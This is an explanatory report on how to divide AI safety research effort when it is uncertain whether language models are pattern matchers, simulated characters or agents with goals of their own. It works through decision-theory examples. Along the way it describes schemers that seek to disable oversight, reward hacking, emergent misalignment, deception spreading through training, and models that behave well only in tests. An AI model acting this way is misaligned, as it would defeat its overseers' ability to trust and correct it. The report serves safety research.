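# Allocating safety research under uncertainty about the nature of language models

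## The rival pictures of a language model and the safety work each favours

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict how a text will continue. Companies build assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude on top of these networks, and safety researchers try to keep the assistants from doing harm. They study what happens inside the networks, edit the training text, test models for deceptive behaviour and design safeguards for their use. Each of these kinds of work is an intervention, and interventions compete for researchers' time.

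How much a safety intervention achieves depends partly on what kind of thing a language model is, which researchers disagree about. Some hold that a model reproduces surface patterns of its training text. Others hold that it predicts text by simulating characters, including the assistant. Still others think that training can give the network goals of its own, which belong to no character. This report calls each of these views a picture (philosophers would say an ontology), meaning an account of what a language model is from which predictions about its behaviour follow. Nobody knows which picture is right, yet laboratories, funders and individual researchers have to divide their effort now. They have to decide how to spread that effort, which options do well under several pictures, and how much it is worth to learn more before choosing.

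### How developers make an assistant

Training has two stages. In the first, pre-training, an algorithm runs through web pages, books, code and other text, and adjusts the network's parameters to give a higher probability to the token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) that came next in the text. The resulting network takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) expresses this distribution as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). To produce text, a program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. Researchers call a network at this stage a base model.

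A network needs many abilities to predict text well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a network can continue correctly only if it has some version of the multiplication algorithm. A base model can already serve as a crude assistant if the developer writes the opening of a dialogue between a user and a helpful "Assistant", inserts the user's question, and lets the network continue with the Assistant's turn. Askell and colleagues did this in 2021 by placing fourteen sample conversations before the question.

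Post-training then changes the parameters again so that the Assistant responds as the developer wants. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, describe the usual steps for recent models. Developers first train the network on problems with step-by-step solutions written by people. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and so makes similar ones more likely. The reward may be based on human judgement. In that case, people rank the model's answers, developers train a second network to reproduce the rankings, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to favour answers that score well. In mathematics and programming, software can check the answer directly, and the reward depends on passing the check. This kind of training produced the "reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Kempt and Lavie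 count OpenAI's o1 as the first.

Pre-training favours text that resembles what people wrote, while reinforcement learning favours text that earns the reward. Much of the disagreement about what a language model is concerns how much reinforcement learning changes the network that pre-training produced. The amount of post-training grew substantially during 2025, according to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a plain-language summary of the essay by Marks and colleagues.

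### The pattern-matching picture

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) named the pattern-matching picture and gave its standard statement in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argue from linguistics that a language is a system of signs, each pairing a form with a meaning, and that training text contains only the forms. They conclude that a network trained on text has no access to the meanings and can only be "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely they are to go together.

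Bender and colleagues argue that the sense in a language model's output comes from the reader. They say people understand an utterance by building a partial mental model of whoever produced it, including what that person knows and intends, and do so out of habit even when there is no such person. They also do not accept high scores on tests of language understanding as evidence that models understand. They cite studies in which researchers removed spurious cues from the test questions, and conclude that the models of the time had been exploiting those cues.

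On this picture, harm comes from the training text and from people's trust in fluent output, and the model has no hidden intention to uncover. A model repeats the prejudices of its sources or reveals personal details it memorised. In one of the paper's cases, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software rendered his Arabic "good morning" as "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew. The remedy is for developers to choose their data carefully, document it, and collect no more than they have budgeted to document. Someone should also be accountable for the system's output.

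The paper also contains an early complaint about misallocated research. Bender and colleagues asked whether the large effort going into measuring language models' performance on understanding benchmarks had led the field "down the garden path". They thought it kept people from working on methods that capture meaning and on smaller, curated datasets for more languages. Whether or not their picture of language models is right, they framed the worry correctly, as one about the research time lost to a mistaken view of what a model is.

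More recent sceptics have narrowed the claim. According to Kempt and Lavie, Felin and Holweg argued in 2024 that a purely statistical system lacks the causal expectations people bring to the world. A person can reject an impossible claim because it conflicts with a theory she already holds, whereas a language model has only the relation between inputs and outputs to go on, so it will be misled by cases that look alike but have different causes. This argument is compatible with a good deal of competence and mainly predicts that models will be brittle.

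Kempt and Lavie think the parrot metaphor suited earlier models but no longer fits, because a parrot gains nothing from its own utterances, whereas a reasoning model uses the text it has just written to try an approach, find the error and go back. This is a serious objection to the word "haphazardly", but less clearly an objection to the claim about meaning, since Kempt and Lavie agree that these models lack grounding and common sense. They also warn that the metaphor leads the public to underestimate the technology, which is a reason to stop using it but doesn't affect whether it is true.

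### The persona picture

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, starts from the same fact, that a network is trained only on text, but draws a very different conclusion. The people who wrote the text had beliefs and aims. The corpus is full of contradictions, but a single document is mostly consistent because it has one author. To predict the rest of a document well, a network therefore has to infer from the opening what sort of author probably wrote it.

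Andreas illustrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia. One group of its authors believes one set of statements, a second group believes a different set, and a third believes both sets, including the contradictions between them. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without author labels, and trained a small network to predict them. A simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When he set the initial state to the average for the first group, 89% of the generated articles contained only statements that group believes. The network as a whole has no beliefs about the toy world, since its articles contradict one another, but it can produce text as an author with definite beliefs would. The author's type is the main thing to learn in this design, so the result shows that prediction can give rise to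 models of authors but is little evidence of how good those models are in a real system. Andreas grants that real language models represent authors much less cleanly.

In the same year, a writer using the name janus supplied the vocabulary that most people now use, as part of what *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) calls the simulators framework. The terms "predictor" and "simulator" describe different things, so they don't compete. The predictor is the network, which takes a sequence of tokens and returns probabilities for the next one. The simulator, as Shanahan and colleagues define it, is the network together with the loop that samples a token and feeds it back. Characters, or simulacra, appear only while the loop runs.

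Shanahan and colleagues illustrate what this implies with a game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, but the chatbot never settles on one and only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user gives up, reads the solution and then regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. They think of roles in the same way. At any point in a conversation there is a distribution over the characters who might be speaking, and further text narrows it. The framing also changes how one should describe a false answer. A model whose training text ends before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may state that France are the champions. In their view, the system is playing a well-informed person from the standpoint of 2018, so the answer is neither a lie nor evidence of a false belief. They describe this as role-play "all the way down",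 because the simulator has no beliefs or goals.

They were writing about base models, which leaves open what reinforcement learning does. Marks and colleagues offer an answer, the persona selection model. In this model, the network learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The Assistant is still a character in text that the network generates, and its traits largely determine how the product behaves. Beckmann and Butlin see this as a shift of emphasis from the simulators framework, in which characters were fleeting and no single one mattered much. In the newer view, the helpful assistant is the default persona, and developers shape it deliberately. The clearest example of this shaping is Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out a character and its values.

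In its strictest form the persona picture has it that a post-trained model is still only a predictor. Training on an example works roughly like giving the predictor a piece of evidence about who is speaking. If h is a hypothesis about the speaker, x the prompt and y the response in the training example, then

P(h | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, h) · P(h | x).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives a 1% probability to the Assistant being a malicious programmer, who writes insecure code half the time, and 99% to its being an honest one, who does so one time in a hundred. One training example of insecure code raises the probability of malice to about 34%, and a second raises it to about 96%. A malicious programmer is malicious in other matters too, so the change should also show up outside programming. This is how Marks and colleagues account for "emergent misalignment", the finding that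 models trained on insecure code expressed a wish to harm people. The same reasoning explains a simple remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the prompt in the training example asks for insecure code. An honest programmer who follows instructions will then write it as readily as a malicious one, so the example is no longer evidence of malice. Marks and colleagues think the strict form of this picture goes somewhat too far, because post-trained models contain some internal features that their base models lack.

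This picture favours safety work on the Assistant's character. Fiction about AI is full of bad examples, such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator, so Marks and colleagues want developers to add stories to the training text about AI systems that behave admirably, particularly ones with traits that fiction seldom depicts, such as being at ease with being switched off. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) starts from the related concern that if post-training assembles the Assistant out of fragments of many speakers, the Assistant inherits whatever values those fragments contain, including some nobody intended. The picture also affects small choices in post-training. A developer who wants an assistant to keep its instructions confidential should reward "I can't say" and not "I don't know", because a liar would give the second answer. If the network represents the Assistant's deceptions much as it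 represents those of people in its training text, researchers already know what to look for inside it.

### The agent picture

The best-known image of the agent picture is a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a friendly mask. The monster stands for the network and the mask for the Assistant. Marks and colleagues, who describe the view without adopting it, compare the network to an actor who plays Hamlet and has him call for higher pay for actors. Unlike the actor, the shoggoth has no human psychology, so its goals might be ones that no person would think of. Someone who understood the Assistant perfectly could still misjudge the system, because the network can override the character and might drop it altogether in situations far from its training.

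Networks can acquire goal-directed behaviour without imitating anyone. Marks and colleagues note that reinforcement learning has taken networks from random parameters to superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go without any human games to learn from. Its effect on a network that has already learned to portray many characters is a separate question.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has a recent account of how training selects motives, the behavioral selection model. One of its authors restates it in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. The account deals in "cognitive patterns", meaning whatever internal processing drives a model's actions. Training strengthens some patterns and weakens others, so one can ask which patterns act, during training, in ways that bring about their own survival into deployment, when the public uses the model. Several quite different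 motives pass this test:

- A fitness-seeker wants the reward, or the influence that comes with being selected, for its own sake.
- A schemer has some other long-term goal, and behaves as training requires because that gets it into a position of power.
- A kludge is a bundle of narrower aims that happened to pay off in training, such as flattering the user or writing the expected test results straight into a program.

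If one way of acting earns the most reward in training, all of these patterns produce it, so researchers cannot tell them apart by observing behaviour there. The patterns lead to different behaviour in deployment. A schemer will look for chances to disable oversight or influence how developers train later models, while a kludge is unlikely to carry out a competent plan of a kind it never encountered in training. The difference matters in practice for reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the test. Researchers see a lot of reward hacking, and how alarming it is depends on the motive behind it.

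The author admits that the model omits the effect of an AI's own reflection on its motives, and that reflection might turn out to be their dominant cause. The model also falls short as support for the agent picture, because a cognitive pattern that training selects could be a trait of the Assistant just as well as a goal of the bare network. If it is a trait of the Assistant, the persona picture describes it equally well. The selection argument implies a shoggoth only if one also assumes that post-training builds goals outside the characters.

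Proposals that take hidden motives seriously tend to go beyond observing ordinary behaviour. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* argues for also studying models' internals, which may be organised differently beneath similar behaviour, and for running experiments that intervene to distinguish between rival motives. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests that developers satisfy some unintended motives. For example, they can easily give a high score to an AI that wants one from a grader, and the AI may then be more willing to reveal that motive. This would do little about a schemer, whose goal is by assumption hard to satisfy. The natural priority against a schemer is safeguards that work even when the model is trying to get around them.

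### From operating system to shoggoth

The persona and agent pictures differ by degree, and Marks and colleagues arrange the views between them by how much agency each attributes to the network itself. They use agency to mean, roughly, having preferences about the future and choosing actions for their consequences.

The operating system view is at the opposite end of the range from the shoggoth and assigns the network no goals of its own. On this view, the network runs a simulation that contains the Assistant, and it doesn't use the Assistant for its own ends, just as the laws of physics don't use people. In the strict version, the network is still a pure predictor after post-training. A looser version allows for minor additions, such as a filter that keeps sexual content out of everything the simulation produces, but doesn't count them as new goals.

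The router view lies between them. It holds that post-training builds a mechanism that chooses which persona to enact. If a developer rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, for example, the mechanism could earn the reward by selecting whichever persona held the user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even though none of its personas has that goal. Marks and colleagues consider a router much less worrying than a shoggoth. It is crude compared with the personas it selects, and its "goal" should be easy to guess from the training that produced it. It also cannot drop the personas and act directly, because some persona is always speaking.

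Even so, a router can deceive users. In one example, a network can simulate two personas: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the model to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to simulate an Alice who knows the results and lies about knowing them. Or it might simulate Alice on every other subject and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. Bob's denial is honest, so no character has lied, but the user gets the same false impression. Looking for a character's dishonest intent inside the network would therefore fail to catch the deception in the second case.

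Marks and colleagues add a second dimension, for personas that come between the network and the Assistant. A human-like "actor" persona might be playing the Assistant and using the role for its own ends. Or the network might be generating a story in which a helpful assistant is later corrupted. The Assistant itself would have no such plan, so examining its character would not reveal one. The actor and the story would both still draw on the training text, so work on that text might address them.

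Marks and colleagues give a reason to expect real systems to sit near the persona end. Post-training consists almost entirely of dialogues in which the desired behaviour is something a knowledgeable, decent person might do, and a network that can already simulate such people can easily produce that behaviour. Learning should tend to adapt existing abilities, much as evolution turned one forelimb into arms, wings and flippers. But the argument depends on the kind of training, and may weaken as reinforcement learning grows or moves into tasks that no human character has performed. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is.

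The pattern-matching picture does not fit on this scale, because its defenders agree with the operating system view that the network has no goals but deny that there is a character worth understanding. If the operating system view is right, making an assistant safe reduces to giving the Assistant safe intentions, but if the network is a shoggoth with goals of its own, the same work improves only the mask.

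### The decision problem

A funder who assigns some probability to each picture has a single budget to divide among lines of work like these.

| Picture | Interventions it makes look promising | Proposed in |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern-matching | Curating and documenting training data; holding deployers accountable for output | Bender and colleagues |
| Persona | Good AI characters in training text; inoculation prompting; looking inside the network for familiar human traits | Marks and colleagues |
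| Agent | Studying internals and intervening to separate rival motives; satisfying cheap unintended motives | *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations*; Redwood Research |

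## What the uncertainty is about and when it changes a decision

People who agree about what a language model is can still divide a safety budget differently. A funder who expects dangerous systems within two years will pass over a research programme that needs a decade, while one who expects them within twenty may support it. Funders may also disagree about how hard alignment is, meaning getting a system to pursue what its developers intend. Or they may care about different harms. Bender and colleagues wrote about prejudice, privacy and accountability, and someone who rejects the parrot metaphor can still put those harms first because she thinks they matter more.

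We can separate disagreement about what the network is from other disagreements by asking whether both funders would still disagree about the budget if they knew for certain what kind of thing it is. If they would, their remaining disagreement is about timing, difficulty or values.

Uncertainty about how hard the safety problem is may be the easiest to confuse with uncertainty about which picture of language models is right, because people usually treat the persona picture as the hopeful one. Marks and colleagues argue that if the persona picture is completely right, developers face a narrower problem and have better tools for it. But they also list ambition, megalomania, paranoia and resentment among the traits a dangerous character might have, and a capable character with those traits could be very hard to correct. An agent that only wants a high score from a grader might be easier to deal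 with. The uncertainties are still related. If the persona picture becomes less accurate as the amount of training increases, a person's view of timelines should affect which picture she expects to be accurate when systems become dangerous.

### Pictures that are each partly true

A funder might assign 30% to the pattern-matching picture, 50% to the persona picture and 20% to the agent picture. Making the numbers add up to 100% assumes that exactly one picture is right, and defenders often don't claim that their picture is the whole explanation. Anthropic, for instance, is confident that the persona selection model is an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that it is a complete account.

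*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes an attempt to find the mixture in one model, whose assistant is called Qwen3. The experimenters generated about 20,000 documents stating that Qwen3 holds a certain belief, for instance about which molecules an enzyme needs, and that the belief is false. They trained the model on these documents and then asked it about the fact itself. They told the model that it was Qwen3 in some prompts and Claude in another, and one condition had no such prompt. If the network only predicts what its character would say, it should state the falsehood when it is playing Qwen3 and the truth otherwise. If the system is nothing beyond the character, it should state the truth every time, since the character wants to be right and the documents supply the correct answer.

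The results fell in between. The model usually stated harmless falsehoods more often under the Qwen3 prompts than under the others. It stated falsehoods much less often when they could hurt a user, such as a wrong belief about when a toxic compound forms. When the experimenters put the documents in the prompt instead of training on them, the model reported that Qwen3 held the belief, but the model did not act on it. The experimenters conclude that the model is mostly the character and to some extent a predictor of it. They point out that this conclusion is open to doubt because "You are Qwen3" may work as an instruction to behave the way the documents describe.

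A funder who is unsure which of two pictures is true faces a different decision from one who knows that each is partly true. Suppose she gives the persona picture a 50% chance of being the whole truth. Work on the Assistant's character then has an even chance of addressing the whole problem or missing it. Now suppose she knows that the character accounts for half of what a model does and that the rest comes from elsewhere in the network. Work on the character is then sure to achieve something, but it will leave the other half unaddressed. If the dangerous behaviour comes from that half, the gains may count for little, so she needs another safeguard however good the character becomes.

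### Different models, different stages of training

The right picture of a language model may also vary from one network to another. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes findings that some post-trained models can recognise text they wrote themselves, while base models cannot. It interprets this as the models recognising the Assistant. Yet base models already have some of the relevant structure. Marks and colleagues describe work by Lu and others, who found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how Assistant-like the current speaker is. In base models, the same direction seems to represent helpful human characters.

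Developers also post-train models in different ways. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) compares model families and finds that a model trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers was the most robust to changes in the persona assigned in its prompt. On a set of mathematics problems, this kind of training also made models less faithful to the assigned persona. This is some evidence that rewarding results weakens role-play. But the model families also differ in many other ways, and a persona requested in a prompt differs from the Assistant persona that developers train into a model.

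A single network can fit different descriptions in different conditions. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a dialogue. The model continued the text as if it were part of a data file for a programming notebook. Here it looks like a plain text predictor, although the same network plays the Assistant when the formatting is present. It is therefore more useful to ask how well each description accounts for a particular behaviour of a particular model in particular conditions than to ask which description is true.

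### Pictures that nobody has proposed

All three pictures might be wrong. The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists often arrive at a theory by eliminating its rivals, which is unreliable when they have not thought of the true theory. His main cases are nineteenth-century theories of inheritance. Darwin, Galton and Weismann each settled on a theory without considering alternatives that fitted the evidence of the time about as well and that later scientists took up. Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

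Research on language models seems exposed to this problem. The field is young, and its candidates for what a model is come largely from things people already knew, such as parrots, actors and monsters. Marks and colleagues say they do not expect their list of views to be exhaustive, and they allow that "agency" may be an unsuitable concept for the purpose. They also point to a possible bias in the evidence, since the features a network carries over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than the ones it builds later. If so, researchers who look inside models will mostly find what the persona picture leads them to expect, even if the models contain other things.

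The usual way to make room for an unknown theory is to give some credence to "none of the above". This helps less than one might hope, because nobody can say what an unstated theory predicts. Take invented credences of 40% for the persona picture, 40% for the agent picture and 20% for none of the above. An experiment gives a result that had a 90% probability under the persona picture and 10% under the agent picture. If q is its probability under the unknown theory, then

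P(persona | result) = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.2q),

which is 90% if q is 0 and 60% if q is 1. The result favours the persona picture over the agent picture by nine to one in either case. Experiments can therefore show which of two pictures does better while leaving it fairly open whether either is right.

### Whether reinforcement learning will distort the character

An accurate picture of language models can become wrong within two years. Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect assistants to stay close to their characters, and they think heavier post-training affects the two differently.

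One reason post-training might not create goals outside the characters a language model plays is that it may mostly draw out abilities the base model already has. Marks and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. Guo and colleagues found in 2025 that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are uncommon in their pre-training text. In the same year, Donoway and colleagues found that small models trained on difficult chess puzzles appeared to gain abilities from scratch. If post-training can build new abilities at all, much more of it would give goals outside the characters more chance to form, so Marks and colleagues expect this reason to weaken as post-training scales up.

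The other reason, that learning tends to adapt existing abilities, depends more on the kind of task than on the amount of training. It might fail for tasks that no character in the training text performs, such as interpreting genomic data or industrial sensors, or running equipment in hundreds of scattered factories. But people write a great deal about each generation of assistants, and later networks learn from that text, so the idea of an AI assistant may become richer over time and give developers more to build on.

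Marks and colleagues say they did not find that their model became a worse guide to behaviour in 2025, even though post-training grew that year. They offer this as an intuition, without a measurement, and think the model could plausibly either stay useful or become much less useful.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expects reinforcement learning to distort the assistant character. He starts from much the same account of pre-training, in which a base model can simulate almost any author described to it. Post-training fixes the description to something like "a helpful, harmless and honest assistant", and he thinks this works at first. He expects the distortion to come from later training on long tasks, where the reward depends on results.

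He describes several ways it could go wrong. The meaning of the description can shift, so that a convenient turn of phrase no longer counts as dishonest. The priorities can also shift, so that the assistant comes to treat lying as acceptable if a task requires it. Useful sub-goals can become ends in themselves. An assistant may at first gather information or flatter people because it has reasoned that this will help it do its job. That reasoning takes computation and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes it and leaves the habit.

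Kokotajlo does not think this amounts to a shoggoth. In an online discussion of the persona selection model, he said that it would be the same Assistant throughout, and that the distinction between the Assistant and the network breaks down as the network becomes less like a text predictor. He agreed with a comparison to the forelimbs of mammals, in which the end product would descend from the Assistant but need not resemble any character in the training text.

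Neither side has decisive evidence. Kokotajlo offers a plausible mechanism and cites an early sign of it, an OpenAI report of models that hacked a grading system during training and wrote "let's hack" in their reasoning. But several different motives could lead a model to hack its reward. An uneventful 2025 doesn't refute him either, since he expects the effect to become significant as this training grows to use more computing power than pre-training.

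The dispute matters for a safety budget because it affects how long the benefits of work on character last. If Marks and colleagues are right, a well-designed Assistant can carry over into more heavily trained models. If Kokotajlo is right, developers can give a model a good character and then train it away. They would have to examine the character again after the last stage of training, and might do more good by limiting how far reward depends on results alone.

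### How training choices affect which picture is true

Developers can also make a picture more accurate by acting on it. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection requires its model's identity as an AI assistant to stay fixed, because departures from the assistant persona predict misaligned behaviour. It first trained the model on example conversations that establish this identity, then used reinforcement learning on questions about who the model is, including hostile attempts to change the answer. If this works, the persona picture will describe Beam well partly because Reflection believed it.

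The Qwen3 experimenters mention a related hope that post-training could turn a network from a predictor of a character into just the character, leaving no other source of agency to worry about. They also suspect, on what they call weak evidence, that training a model on synthetic documents makes it behave more like a simulator. If so, their method of finding out which description fits a model also changes how well each one fits.

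A developer's choice of how to train a network influences what the network becomes, which causes trouble for standard decision theory. In the framework that the statistician Leonard Savage set out in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), a person lists the possible states of the world, gives each a probability, and picks the act a with the highest expected value, Σ P(s) · V(a, s). The probability of a state s is the same whichever act she picks. That is reasonable when she is deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because her choice doesn't affect the weather.

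Suppose a developer is choosing between two kinds of training and values the outcomes as follows, counting both usefulness and safety. The numbers are invented.

| Training | The character explains the model | The network has goals of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy reward for results | 10 | 4 |
| Only tasks that a human character could do | 8 | 2 |

Heavy reward is better by 2 in both columns, so it always wins if the choice of training doesn't affect the probabilities. But suppose the network has a 60% chance of acquiring goals of its own under heavy reward and only a 20% chance under restricted training. Heavy reward is then worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4, while restricted training is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8, so restricted training is the better choice even though it is worse in both columns.

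The developer can avoid the mistake by using P(s | a), the probability of a state given the act. Alternatively, she can keep Savage's rule and choose states that don't depend on how she trains the network. Whether the network has its own goals does depend on her training, so she can instead put a credence on a claim about how networks respond to a given kind of training, such as "heavy reward for results produces goals outside the characters". The problem hardly arises for an outside researcher with a small grant, because she can treat the nature of next year's models as fixed.

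### The objection that pictures are idle

Someone might respond that nobody needs a picture in the first place. The argument goes like this:

1. A picture matters to a safety decision only through its implications for how a model behaves with and without an intervention.
2. Researchers can measure that behaviour directly, by testing models with and without the intervention.
3. Where a measurement and a picture disagree, the measurement should win, and where they agree, the picture adds nothing.
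4. Therefore researchers should choose interventions by their measured effects and ignore the pictures.

The argument has some force, because people can often make a view fit a result they already know. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a task the Assistant likes and one it dislikes, and let the model complete the user's sentence. In one version, the model chose the side that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. The base model typically gave each side about 50%. So the Assistant's preferences affected text that was supposed to be the user's. Someone who believes in the shoggoth can say that the network has acquired the Assistant's preferences, and someone who holds the operating system view can say that the Assistant's traits have leaked into other characters. Since both can explain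 the result afterward, it is unclear what a developer could have predicted from either view beforehand.

The second premise is the weak one. Researchers can measure behaviour only in conditions they can set up, and many important decisions concern other conditions, such as a more capable successor or a situation in which a hostile model could do real damage. To apply a test result to those conditions, researchers have to judge which differences between the test and the real case matter, and that judgement depends on some view of what produces the behaviour.

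*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contains an example. To test a lie detector, researchers can train a model to lie. The model may learn only a reflex, giving false answers to a certain kind of prompt, or it may adopt deception as a strategy. The false answers could look the same in both cases. A detector that works on the reflex might fail on the strategy, and the number of correct detections in the original test would not show this.

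Extrapolating from test results requires an assumption about what caused them, but that assumption can be much narrower than a full picture of what the model is. Researchers testing the detector need to know whether they have produced a reflex or a strategy. They may not need to know whether a strategy would belong to a character or to the bare network. A record of how well earlier test results held up in later models can also partly justify extrapolation, as long as the next model resembles the earlier ones in the ways that matter. Such a record is least reliable for a model that recognises tests and behaves well only in them.

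Even when pictures make different predictions, the choice may be the same. If one intervention beats another under every picture, and the choice doesn't affect which picture is true, credences are irrelevant to the comparison. Otherwise, suppose the first is better by an amount g under a picture with credence p, and worse by an amount l if that picture is false. The first is the better choice when

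p · g > (1 − p) · l, or equivalently p > l / (g + l).

Uncertainty about pictures affects the decision only if reasonable credences fall on both sides of that threshold.

### Two cases

The objection is strongest for limits on what a system can reach. A developer can withhold passwords, block internet access or require a person's approval before the system spends money. If the model is a brittle pattern matcher, these limits contain its mistakes. If its behaviour comes from a character, they reduce the damage when a user talks the character into something harmful. If the network has goals of its own, the limits remove some of its means of pursuing those goals. A developer can therefore adopt some limits without deciding which of these descriptions is correct.

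It is harder to decide how strict the limits should be without a picture of what the model is. Protection against accidents can be fairly simple, but protection against a system that looks for gaps has to withstand deliberate attack, so it is more expensive and makes the model less useful. Under the persona picture, limits might also have a side effect. Marks and colleagues think that a network may portray the Assistant as resentful if the Assistant believes that people have mistreated it. Ordinary access controls seem unlikely to cause this, since decent people work under them all the time, but harsh or deceptive ones might.

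The uncertainty matters when choosing whether to train a model to answer "I don't know" or "I can't say" when asked about a company's confidential instructions. A test that only counts leaks would rate the two answers equally, but the persona picture predicts that rewarding "I don't know", which is false, makes the Assistant less honest on other subjects. The pattern-matching picture gives no particular reason to expect this. A team with no view of how training generalises might never think to check for it.

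There is some evidence that dishonesty can spread in this way. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that models fine-tuned on wrong answers in narrow fields became dishonest in high-stakes scenarios, for example by lying under pressure. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) argues by analogy that training a model to deny having preferences should have the same result, but does not show this experimentally. However, insecure code and bad medical advice can harm people, so they are much stronger evidence of bad character than a polite denial is. Honesty may also spread. When Anthropic compared ways of making models more honest, variants of training for general honesty on unrelated data performed best.

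In *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, Africa and Pfau (2026) tested something milder. They had the model Qwen 2.5 32B guess from 400 blog posts whether each author was male or female, and it was wrong 29% of the time. They then trained the model either on its correct answers or on false ones, some of which were correct answers with the last line switched, and tested it on unrelated questions. One set was about subjects the Chinese government censors. Training changed the model's answers to these questions, but the two measures of deception were the same whether the training answers were true or false.

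This is weaker evidence against the persona picture than it may seem. An honest person can misjudge who wrote a blog post, so a wrong guess is little evidence about the speaker's character, and the picture gives no reason to expect much change. A fairer test trained the model on 34 persuasive but wrong answers. A simple classifier could recover the right answer from the model's internal state for 74% of them, so the model probably had the correct information in many cases. The training moved the model's answers on censored subjects slightly towards the government's line, but had no effect on a separate test of lying under pressure. Thirty-four examples is very little training data, so a larger set might have a different effect.

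A model's denial can also come from obedience rather than dishonesty. *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs* tests whether models playing experts disclose that they are AI systems. Telling them to prioritise honesty did not solve the problem, but explicit permission to answer honestly about their nature raised disclosure from 23.7% to 65.8%. The paper suggests that models learn to follow instructions rather than a general principle of honesty. If that is right, an assistant that hides its instructions on request is mainly being obedient, and rewarding this behaviour should do less harm to its honesty elsewhere. The harm might not occur if the network learned to switch to a character who really doesn't know, like Bob in the Olympics example.

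A developer can choose before anyone settles this. Answering "I can't say" has a small drawback, because it confirms that there is something to hide. Suppose the harm from that is 1 and the harm from wider dishonesty is 20, both invented numbers. "I can't say" is then worse by 1 if the side effect is not real and better by 19 if it is, so she should prefer it whenever she thinks the side effect has more than a 5% chance of being real. She could also train one copy of the model each way and compare their honesty on unrelated questions. That would answer the question for the model she tested, but she would need some view of why the result came out as it did before relying on it for a model with very different training.

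## Dividing research effort between interventions

Suppose a funder has to divide one year's budget between three lines of safety work. The first improves the Assistant's character and the training text behind it. The second redesigns the rewards in post-training and searches models for hidden goals. The third combines containment, meaning limits on what a system can reach, with plans for responding when something goes wrong. The funder gives the persona picture a credence of 0.5, the agent picture 0.3 and the pattern-matching picture 0.2. For each picture, she estimates how much each line would reduce risk if that picture were right and the line received the whole budget. Nobody has measured these effects, so the table uses invented numbers.

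| Line of work | Persona (0.5) | Agent (0.3) | Pattern-matching (0.2) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character and training data | 10 | 2 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Reward redesign and search for hidden goals | 3 | 10 | 1 | 4.7 |
| Containment and incident response | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.3 |

Character work achieves most if a character drives the model's behaviour. It still helps a little if the model is a pattern matcher, because better training text means better output. Searching for hidden goals achieves most if the model has them. Containment helps moderately whatever the model is. The last column adds up each intervention's payoffs, weighted by the credence in each picture, so character work scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.4.

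The example assumes that exactly one picture is right, that the budget is too small to affect which one is, and that the payoffs of different lines of research add up.

### Expected payoff and diminishing returns

If returns are constant, so that half the budget achieves half the payoff, each percent of the budget adds 0.064 to the expected payoff when spent on character work, 0.053 on containment and 0.047 on the search for hidden goals. If she cares only about the expected payoff, she should therefore spend the whole budget on character work, even though she thinks the persona picture is as likely to be false as true. Under these conditions, uncertainty about what a model is gives her no reason to split the budget.

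Research usually has diminishing returns, because a sensible funder supports the best projects and the best-suited people first. Karnofsky, who co-founded the large funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), guessed in *Worldview Diversification (2016)* that in causes such as farm animal welfare or risks from advanced AI, ten times the money would accomplish only about twice as much.

A square root is a convenient curve of this general kind. It implies that a quarter of the budget achieves half of what the whole budget would. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the shares that go to character work, hidden goals and containment, the funder wants to maximise

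6.4√x₁ + 4.7√x₂ + 5.3√x₃, with x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1.

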